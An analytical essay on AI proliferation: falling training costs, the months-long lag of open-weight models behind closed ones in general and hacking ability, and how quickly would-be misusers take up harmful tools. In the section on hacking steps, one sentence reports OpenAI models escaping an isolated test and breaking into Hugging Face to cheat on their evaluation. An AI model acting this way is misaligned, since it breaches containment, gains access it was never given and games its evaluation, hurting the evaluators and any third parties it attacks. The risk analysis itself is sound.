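The faster rates in the table partly reflect copying from stronger models. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the new model, so when a developer distils a stronger "teacher" model, they leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute. Someone with no stronger model to learn from would probably wait longer than the table suggests.

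### Why the leader can stay ahead

Each efficiency improvement that lets a small company reach last year's frontier (the access effect) can also raise the frontier, because the leader applies the same improvement to a much larger budget. If budgets stay constant and both have equal access to new methods, the small company stays behind the leader by the same length of time.

Training costs for frontier models are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so an actor with a fixed budget waits longer for each new generation of capabilities. If the leader reaches one capability a year after another, the follower takes about five and a half months longer to match the later one at the best-guess rate, and almost a year longer at the paper's historical rates. This spending is very concentrated. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on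 computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. That money also pays for experiments and for serving customers, so it is only a loose guide to training budgets.

Leaders may also get new methods first. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Cloutier and colleagues find that the gap between open and closed models repeatedly widens when one laboratory gets a method such as reasoning to work, then narrows once the others work out how. Hardware costs differ too. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, by Epoch AI's figures, partly because Google pays production cost for its own chip, without Nvidia's profit margin. Leaders can also learn from open-weight developers by reading their papers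 and inspecting their models' weights, which helps the leaders stay ahead.

A performance ceiling has the opposite effect. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and no amount of spending can improve them much further. Once the leader is near the ceiling, almost all the benefit of further efficiency gains goes to everyone else. A ceiling can also be practical, as when a voice-controlled appliance already recognizes every command it needs to. But in contests such as financial trading, Pilz and colleagues expect even a tiny lead to remain valuable, because only beating the other side counts.

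Hacking is partly a contest of this kind. But some harms need only a fixed level of ability, so the leader's progress may not help the victims. In the paper's example, even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. For such harms, the price of X matters no matter how far ahead Y is.

### The price of a family car

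*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge dissertation from July of that year, forecast that by 2029 training a model as good as the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car. Training a model like Microsoft's small Phi-3 would cost $83, about the price of a family restaurant meal. The forecast extended a trend reported by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in which costs fall about 4-fold a year, or 1,000-fold in five years. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, which would fall to $100,000 over that period. A starting cost of $40 million would fall to $40,000, closer to the price of an ordinary car.

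The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen faster than Kembery expected. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index Scher used. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and July 2025, the compute needed to score 20 fell 8.6-fold a year, or about 150-fold in total. Chips also became about 2.5 times cheaper for the same performance, so a $100 million cost would have fallen to roughly $260,000 in those 28 months. At Kembery's rate, it would have fallen to about $4 million.

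For a capability level that a model first reached in July 2024, the fitted fall was even steeper, about 200-fold in a year. I trust that figure much less because it starts from Llama 3.1-405B, one of the models the critic called inefficient, and depends heavily on EXAONE 4.0, a tiny model whose high score the critic could not explain.

The forecast therefore looks cautious if matching a model means matching its scores, but matching everything the model can do is harder. Epoch AI notes that small distilled models often do worse at recalling knowledge, and would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. The fast rates also become implausible over long periods, since a 15-fold fall each year for five years would reduce a $100 million cost to about $130. Kembery warned that progress might plateau, and at some point it presumably will.

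The most worrying capabilities of 2026 also appeared in newer models and probably started at a higher price. Each tenfold increase in that starting price adds about ten months to the wait at the best-guess rate of price decline, or 1.8 years at historical rates.

### Where the model is weakest

The formulas calculate performance from computing power, assuming the developer has enough data and knows how to use both. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that large training runs are difficult to engineer and that compute alone doesn't guarantee a powerful model. The investment i covers only the final training run. According to Epoch AI, AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments, and even the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so a newcomer with only enough money for one run would probably fail.

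The rule that large investors reach dangerous capabilities first holds mainly for general-purpose models. AlphaFold, a specialised protein-prediction program, took about a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Specialised biological models could therefore help someone develop a weapon without a frontier budget.

It also matters whether efficiency improves equally for large and small training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× to 60× a year, and warns that small, unmonitored clusters could eventually train catastrophically dangerous models. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, governments could no longer prevent such training by monitoring large data centres.

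Recent experiments suggest that small training runs benefit less from better algorithms. Epoch AI describes a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM in a run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, near the scale of recent large models, the transformer would need over 20,000 times less. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which stopped at 10^18 operations or below.

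If this is roughly right, a hobbyist gets much less out of each year's progress than a large company, and individuals may be further from training their own dangerous models than a single yearly rate suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also holds that past progress has largely favoured large scales, but adds that developers short of compute might learn to make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

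A smooth price curve also can't be used to predict when the leader will gain a capability, only roughly when a follower will match the leader's performance after that. Performance tends to improve smoothly with compute, but a capability can appear quite suddenly, as exploit writing did between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Efficiency also improves in jumps because it comes from separate inventions, as Pilz and colleagues note in the 2025 version of their paper. A government that watches only what cheap models can do today gets little warning, since a follower just below the threshold may look harmless.

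Finally, the formulas leave out the cost of running a model, which is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark result has dropped by 5× to 10× a year, with better algorithms accounting for about 3× a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools one estimate of running efficiency with three of training efficiency and gets an efficiency gain of about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×.

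Developers can cut some of the cost of training a model by accepting a higher cost to run it. A reasoning model writes out a long train of thought before it answers, so it can reach a high score with less training but more computation per question. Scher compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models released about seven months apart. The newer one used a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks, but cost more to run because its answers were much longer. Some of the measured fall in training costs therefore comes from shifting costs to users.

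Scher doubts that this matters much for catastrophic misuse, because the cost per task is usually small. Scher cites a study in which a successful exploit cost about $24. In Epoch AI's tests, the successful attacks on Firefox were also cheap enough for an individual to afford, but most of the failed attacks on Chrome were not. Someone who downloads a published model has no computing cost except running it.

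## How many months open-weight models trail the frontier

How fast a dangerous capability reaches the public depends heavily on the capability lag, the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Independent estimates since October 2025 range from about two to ten months, with most between four and seven. They measure different abilities in different ways, and they differ on whether the lag is growing.

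### How to compute a lag

The calculation compares scores on a single test. As yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes it:

gap = D − T

D is the open-weight model's release date. T is the earliest date by which any closed model had scored at least as high.

Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. It scored 51 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The first closed model to reach that score was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out on March 5, so GLM-5.2 trailed it by 103 days, or 3.4 months.

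The formula gives the time since a closed model reached the level that an open-weight model has just matched. It ignores every level that no open-weight model has reached, so it doesn't measure the distance to the best closed model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 on the same index, for example, and in June nobody could tell how long an open-weight model would need to reach 60. If a closed developer makes an unusually large jump, the measured lag can stay short while the distance to the best model grows.

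A difference of a point or two on a capability index can change an open-weight model's estimated lag by months. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In April 2026, GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, just under the 150.00 scored by GPT-5, which was eight months old. Thirteen days later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60, above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. Measured against these closed models, a difference of 1.7 points cuts the lag from eight months to five. Each score has an uncertainty range about ten points wide, so a lag estimated from one model on one index is unlikely to be accurate to the month.

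### General ability

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average, or about 7 points on its index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, repeated the measurement for January to May 2026 and found a gap of four months, or 8 points. Tech Jack Solutions' summary of the result gives a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

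The 2026 result's average lag of four months is hard to reconcile with its 8-point gap. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to close. Subtraction on Epoch AI's published scores also gives lags of at least 5.7 months for Kimi K2.5, eight for GLM-5.1 and five for Kimi K2.6. These are all longer than the four-month average, so Epoch AI must match models differently from the formula above. Four months is probably best read as the low end for general ability.

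Other broad measurements give longer lags. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind in September 2026. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold and an open-weight model passing the same one. The lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten on the eight private ones, whose questions are not freely available.

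The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models for the American government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its set-up wasn't lowering the model's performance.

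To combine 15 benchmarks into one scale, CAISI borrowed item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students who answer questions of unequal difficulty. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits θ and δ to the results of 35 models and sets the scale so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead has odds of ten to one and solves it about 91% of the time. The method can compare models that took different sets of tests, which helps because new benchmarks replace old ones every year. But it gives each model only a single score. A model that is excellent at short puzzles and poor at long projects gets a middling θ, so its estimated lag will be wrong for both kinds of work.

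### Hacking

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking. It gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in web applications, with five attempts at each. A technically trained person who knew little about security, such as a data analyst, could do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 required more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) puts the lag behind Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

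AISI also had the models attack The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network on which it later tested Kimi K3. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete all 32 steps of the attack. AISI ran each model ten times. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. On average, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

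AISI's headline figure of four to seven months comes from these two results for GLM-5.2. In unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The headline range seems to slightly understate the lag for open-weight models as a group. On the simulated network, DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading model for hacking even then.

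CAISI used different tests and, like AISI on its short tasks, found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. The best closed models were well ahead by then. On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for each stage of building an exploit against Chrome's code engine, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available credit, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these tests, so the scores measure what the models can do, not what a customer could get them to do.

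Lyptus Research, another group that studies hacking by AI, tested models on 291 tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. It compared models by their time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. To find this, researchers estimate the human time for each task and fit a curve of the model's success rate against it. Peters (2025) describes this approach, which follows the evaluation organisation METR, in *extending cyber task horizons*. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* gives the horizons of the two best models in the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, as 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

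Lyptus estimates that the best models' horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, which is coincidentally the same as the open-weight lag. Together, the two figures imply that an open model can manage tasks about half as long as the best closed model can at the same time.

In October 2026, Barry placed the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and found it level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Ho had compiled the public evidence for an earlier version of this index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The jc-aiwiki notes on that article describe about 15 benchmarks, most of them about building exploits.

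### Why the figures differ

GLM-5.2 shows how much depends on the choice of test. The table counts every lag to the same release date, June 16, 2026.

| Measurement of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at the same level | That model's release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | April 16, 2026 for Opus 4.7 | Under 2 months |
| yaroslavvb, general index | GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 3.4 months |
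| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 6.1 months |
| AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 6.7 months |

Part of the spread in these estimates comes from contamination. Public benchmark questions circulate online, often with the answers, and end up in training data. Developers also train on similar tasks because customers look at the scores. To avoid this, CAISI wrote PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a popular public test of software engineering, they scored 75% and 81%. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which would make the lag on that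 test longer than 4.3 months and Z.ai's claim far too favourable.

Contamination doesn't explain the whole difference, because scores also bunch together on a test that the best models have nearly mastered. Private tests have biases that make the lag look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse without anyone noticing. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests. The private figures still seem a better guide to misuse, since an attacker mostly faces systems that appear in no benchmark.

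The lag also depends on the length of the task. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was 2.2 months behind on the general index that yaroslavvb uses, five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and more than seven on the simulated network. Small differences in reliability compound over a long chain of steps. For example, a model that gets each of 32 steps right 99% of the time would finish 72% of its attempts, while one at 97% would finish 38%. AISI treats its network result as the weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

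The length of a lag depends on whether it is counted to the day a model is announced or first offered as a service, or to the day its weights are published. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks after announcing it. For unmonitored use, the date that matters is the day the weights appear, which adds about two weeks to some of the lags.

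The start date makes a bigger difference. A closed model exists inside the company before anyone outside can use it, and evaluators rarely know for how long. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The lag is four months from release and seven from completion. Axios noted in August that some American developers were slowing their releases over security risks. Such delays shorten the lag measured from release, even if open-weight developers work no faster.

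Closed companies may also hold models that they never release, so lags based on public models probably understate how far ahead those companies are. The date to measure a lag from depends on the question. Defenders' time to prepare starts when the developer gives them access to the model, through either release or managed access. The risk from a thief or an insider starts when the company finishes the model.

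These choices also affect the trend. AISI's figures for the lag in hacking fell between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI's for general ability rose slightly. On yaroslavvb's chart, the lag peaked at almost ten months when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and it has since shrunk to between two and three and a half months. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and it has grown since. V3 trailed the frontier by much more than R1, a reasoning model released a month later, so a single release can set the apparent direction of the trend. The evidence doesn't support a confident claim that the lag is shrinking or growing in general.

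### Catching up with April 2026

AISI warned that its July estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Those jumps were among the largest the institute had ever seen, and the open-weight models it tested in July had caught up only with closed models from before them.

According to the notes at jc-aiwiki, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. If open-weight developers had stayed their usual four to seven months behind that trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027.

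Kimi K3 was the first serious candidate, but it fell short. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network in one of ten runs, while the two most capable closed models had done so in six and seven. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes it as a much more reliable hacking agent than earlier open-weight models, but reports that it solved none of the challenges in the hardest set.

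GLM-5.3 followed in August, and the evidence on it is split. Lambert wrote that "by all measures" it crossed the threshold that Mythos Preview had set, and the analysis for Anthropic also found that it could build complete exploits on its own. If so, it trailed Mythos Preview by between four and five months. But Barry's figure of six to seven months, based on an index of many benchmarks, would put GLM-5.3 level with the frontier in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, so Lambert's "by all measures" goes too far. The two lags can both be right, because Z.ai had trained the model specifically on hacking tasks, while the index also covers other abilities.

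Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks in AISI's December test, which used three new networks with stronger defences. AISI takes Mythos 5 to represent the closed frontier of June 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was roughly four to five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Open-weight developers had therefore caught up with one of the largest jumps on record in about the usual time.

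*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first of the three test networks as a small company with real-time antivirus on every machine and weaker login methods turned off. *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on that network in three of ten tries and Mythos 5 in two of ten. With so few tries, a difference of one success isn't meaningful, and a real difference between the models could easily go unnoticed. Neither model finished the hardest network. The networks were new, so contamination is an unlikely explanation for the result.

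Moonshot tried to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing hacking data from its training data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Outsiders have no version trained on the full data to compare it with, so they can't tell how much ability this removed. The released model still matched the best closed models of June, and it refused none of AISI's tasks.

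### What an attack costs on each kind of model

AISI's July tests also compared prices. A run on the simulated network used up to 100 million tokens.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed price divided by open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full run on the network | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 | 1.8 |
| One full run on the network | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 |
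| One short task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| One short task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |

The figures for short tasks cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, which are presumably the easier ones. All prices are those the developers advertise for their own services. AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, and an attacker who buys or rents hardware would pay a different amount. The order of magnitude is still informative, since at these prices one network run on Opus 4.5 costs as much as 71 on V4-Pro.

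More runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds, because a model that always stalls at the same step will stall there in all 71 runs. Letting a model work for longer may help more. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus raised the model's budget from two million tokens to ten million. At a doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress, which is more than the open-weight lag.

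This result comes from one closed model, and open-weight models may gain less from extra tokens. If they gain a similar amount, an attacker with a cheap open-weight model could reach the level of a recent closed model by spending five times as much per task. The closed model would also improve with a bigger budget and stay ahead, but some systems take only a fixed level of skill to break into. For the owners of those systems, a lag measured at equal budgets can overstate how long they have before attackers with open-weight models reach that level.

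By December, a successful attack still cost little enough for almost any attacker to afford, including a lone individual. Faisal puts Kimi K3.1 Pro's cost at about $42 per successful run on a network with better defences than the one in July.

### From a server to a home computer

When a model's weights are released, not everyone can immediately use it in private. Saxe describes an attacker running GLM-5.2 on eight Nvidia H200 chips in a warehouse. Most individuals would have to go through a rental or hosting company, which has a payment record and could notice what they are doing. If a model fits on a gaming computer, its owner can prepare an attack offline without creating such a record or anyone else knowing.

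Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models running on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. This implies that capabilities reach the public in two stages. First, a large open-weight model catches up with the closed one after some months, and states, companies and organised criminals can run it unobserved. Later, a small model reaches the same level, and individuals can do the same on their own computers. This removes an opportunity to intervene, because they don't need a company to host the model or rent them hardware.

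If the one-year rule holds for hacking, home computers would be able to run models with the abilities of Mythos Preview by about April 2027. That date is extrapolated from general performance, and the finding behind the rule predates the hacking models of 2026. Small models tend to recall fewer facts than large ones. If they are also less reliable over long chains of steps, a small model could match an old frontier model's benchmark scores well before it could carry out the same attacks. Falling costs tend to shorten that delay, as do compressed versions of large models, which Saxe expected to reduce the hardware an attacker needs.

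### Biology

None of these measurements shows how far open-weight models trail in biology, where misuse could do the most harm. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. But CAISI graded only whether the models complied and how much relevant detail they gave, not whether their answers were correct, so the result is evidence about safeguards rather than ability.

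CAISI's general science tests come somewhat closer. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, while three leading closed models scored 91% to 96%. On FrontierScience's olympiad questions, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and the closed models scored 79% to 83%. These gaps are small, but both tests are public, the models already score close to the maximum on the first, and neither tests practical laboratory problems.

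To measure a lag in biology comparable with the one in hacking, evaluators would need to give successive open-weight and closed models the same unpublished biology tasks, with safeguards off, and grade the answers for accuracy. The hacking lag is a poor substitute. According to Axios, Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise hacking in controlled environments, where a computer can immediately check whether an attempt has worked. Most laboratory work can't be checked that quickly, so open-weight models could take longer to catch up in biology. But the lag could be shorter if novices mostly need written knowledge.

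## From available to used: how quickly people take up a harmful tool

When a developer publishes a model that can help with an attack, many more people could attempt it, but someone still has to decide to try and then manage everything the model can't do. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific background to make or obtain bioweapons. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, predicted that other developers would soon match the model and that a freely downloadable equivalent would follow. Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, granted that few people want to hurt others with bioweapons, even if they suddenly have better means. Laboratory materials might also be a bigger obstacle than know-how.

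### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a simple model of how a new product spreads among the people who might buy it. If F is the share of them who have adopted it so far, the rate of new adoption is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The factor 1 − F is the share of people who have not adopted. Each of them adopts on their own at a rate p, for instance after reading about the product, and by imitation at a further rate qF, which rises as more people adopt. The result is an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up as people copy each other, and levels off when few are left to adopt.

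For consumer products, p averages about 0.03 a year and q about 0.38, according to a 1990 review by Sultan, Farley and Lehmann. Suppose that 1,000 people would eventually misuse some tool, and that they take it up at these rates.

| Time since release | Share who have adopted | People out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.25% | 2 or 3 |
| 6 months | 1.6% | 16 |
| 1 year | 3.6% | 36 |
| 2 years | 8.5% | 85 |
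| 5 years | 33% | 331 |
| 10 years | 81% | 813 |

Half of the group has adopted the tool after about 6.5 years, but the first person adopts it after an average of only 12 days. At the start, each of the 1,000 people has a 3% yearly adoption rate, which gives 30 adoptions a year across the group.

For misuse, the beginning of the curve can matter more than the middle, where a company finds most of its customers, because a single user may be enough to cause a disaster. The timing of the first use depends on the number of potential misusers more than on imitation. If people imitate each other half as much, the midpoint moves from 6.5 years to 9.6, but the first adopter still arrives after 12 days. Doubling the number of potential misusers to 2,000 brings the first adopter forward to day six and leaves the midpoint unchanged. With only ten potential misusers, the average wait for the first would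 be over three years. Fraud has many more potential misusers than bioterrorism, which is one reason to expect AI-assisted fraud long before AI-assisted bioterrorism, even if both became possible on the same day.

These numbers only illustrate how the model behaves. The model assumes a fixed group of people who are all alike, who all eventually adopt the product and who never give it up. None of these assumptions fits misuse well. The group grows as hardware gets cheaper, the tool improves every few months, and one skilled gang can do more damage than a hundred hobbyists. Criminals also hide their methods, which slows imitation, although news of one successful attack can reach thousands of people at once. Forecasters can rarely estimate p and q well until sales are near their peak, and for a harmful tool they would have to estimate them from the few users who got caught.

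### Who can absorb a new weapon

The Bass model doesn't account for actors who want a technology but can't use it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz built his adoption-capacity theory around such cases in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that two factors determine who adopts a military innovation and how fast it spreads. The first is the innovation's financial intensity, which depends on the cost per unit and on whether a civilian market helps to pay for the technology. The second is organisational capital, roughly an armed force's ability to change its training, structure and idea of its purpose.

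Aircraft carriers require a great deal of money and reorganisation, and few navies have ever operated them well. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require less reorganisation. Suicide bombing is the most useful of Horowitz's cases here because it costs almost nothing, yet it still spread unevenly. Older groups with settled ways of operating, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt it, while many younger groups did.

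On this theory, a tool that needs little money and little reorganisation should spread quickly and give its first user only a brief advantage. A downloaded hacking model is close to such a tool, so a group's budget and size would be poor predictors of whether it will use one. Habit might still matter, because a ransomware gang that already makes money has less reason to change its methods than a newcomer who has none.

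But many harmful projects still need an organisation. Laundering the money from a large theft takes accomplices who trust each other. A pathogen project needs premises, equipment and months of discreet work. Horowitz's theory still mostly applies to such projects, because the model can replace some of the advisers but not the premises or equipment.

### Normal technology, abnormal users

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow uptake. It distinguishes the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products, their adoption by individual people and firms, and their diffusion through society. Methods can improve very fast while the later stages are slow, because people, organisations and institutions have to change first. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors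 because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly in fields where errors can be fatal, because regulators and users want evidence that it is reliable. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

They also doubt that anyone can build a model that is impossible to misuse. Whether a persuasive email is marketing or fraud depends on facts the model usually doesn't have. They would put most defences elsewhere, for example in email filters and software updates.

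However, many of these obstacles apply to legitimate organisations but not to criminals. A hospital has to get a tool through procurement, satisfy regulators, train its staff and answer for mistakes, while a criminal can start using it the same day. Reliability also matters less to criminals, at least in hacking and fraud. An attack that fails on 99 targets and works on the hundredth may still be profitable, but a hospital could not use a diagnostic tool that failed that often.

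The record of misuse supports the reply on people's willingness to take up new tools, as with the criminals who switched to their victims' AI keys. But people can pick up a tool quickly without getting much out of it, and the evidence on how much they get out of it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Its 157 participants, all below the level of expert hackers, attempted three complete attack chains, half of them with AI models and half without.

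The AI users did not do significantly better on complete attacks, and nearly everyone in both groups failed the harder chains. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with a technical background. It helped novices most at the beginning, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to some mix of basic skills and the motivation to keep going. Safeguards slowed people down. Half of the AI users ran into refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

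That trial is already a poor guide to hacking at the end of 2026. It tested 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with their safeguards in place, which users of an open-weight model could remove. It also measured how well a person works with a model, but an attacker can now leave most of the work to the model. Still, access to a capable assistant did not by itself turn novices in the trial into hackers.

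Anthropic makes a related observation about science in its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5. In its experience, getting the best scientific work out of a model takes scientific expertise, skill with AI and often several rounds of iteration, and performance drops rapidly when the user steers the model badly. Attackers don't have to wait for procurement approval, but they still have to learn how to use the tool unless it needs no steering.

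### The remaining rungs

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an actor's distance to harm as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how hard the harm is to cause, regardless of how bad it would be. The rungs are what the actor has to work with, such as expertise, money, equipment, materials, staff and access. Every actor starts with some rungs, and AI adds more by supplying information, writing code or finding out why something failed. Whether the actor can then reach the gate depends on how many rungs are still missing. A model that explains uranium enrichment barely helps a novice who has no centrifuges or uranium, but it might save time for a state that has both.

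In a real attack, each step usually has to succeed, which the picture obscures by making the rungs look interchangeable. A novice with an even chance at each of five steps has about a 3% chance of finishing. If AI raises the chance of success at two of the steps to 90%, the chance of finishing rises to about 10%, more than three times as high but still low. If one of the other steps is close to impossible, help with the rest barely matters.

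Most steps in hacking take place on computers. A model can look for a flaw, write the exploit, move through the network and copy the data, and it gets immediate feedback on whether each attempt worked. Failures cost a few dollars, and many attempts can run in parallel. CSIS cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test, exploited a previously unknown flaw and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on their evaluation. The models carried out much of the process themselves, though a human thief would still have had to turn the stolen data into money.

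Biology has more steps that a computer can't perform. Somebody has to obtain materials and equipment, work with their hands, and wait for living things to grow. A failed attempt can waste days or weeks, and the cause may be hard to find. Reliability therefore matters much more than in hacking, since few people could repeat a long secret project a hundred times.

In research published in August 2026, scientists used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. As CSIS points out, this took expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory work, so it is little evidence of what novices could do with AI. But it suggests that AI can extend what a well-equipped laboratory or a capable insider can do.

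### Novices in the laboratory

AI models outperformed human experts on many written biology tests before anyone knew whether this would help a beginner in a laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a virology troubleshooting test on which the leading model scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialities. Access to a model should have made a large difference to novices if answers like these were all they lacked.

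The largest trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found no such difference. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

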